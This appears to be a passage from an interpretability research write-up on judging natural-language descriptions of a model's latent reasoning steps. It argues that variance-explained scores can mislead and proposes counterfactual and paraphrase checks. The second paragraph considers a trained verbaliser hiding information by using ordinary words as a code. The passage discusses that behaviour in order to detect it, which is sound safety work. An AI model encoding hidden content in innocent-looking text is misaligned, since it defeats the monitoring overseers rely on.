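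A high FVE would be even weaker evidence for a description at a latent step than in ordinary text. Suppose 95% of the variance in the latent vectors reflects the question and 5% reflects the intermediate result. A description that only restated the question could reach an FVE of 0.95, well above that of any of the Claude NLAs, without mentioning the result. A fairer measure would be how much the description improves a reconstruction that already uses the question. On three-step arithmetic, researchers could also change the numbers in the question and check whether the description changes to match, for example from "16" to "15".

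Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a model can't be put into words. If latent reasoning moved far from language, an AV trained for reconstruction might start using ordinary words as a code. Paraphrasing its output would help reveal this. A French translation, for example, should preserve the meaning of a real description but would probably destroy a code that depended on the exact words.
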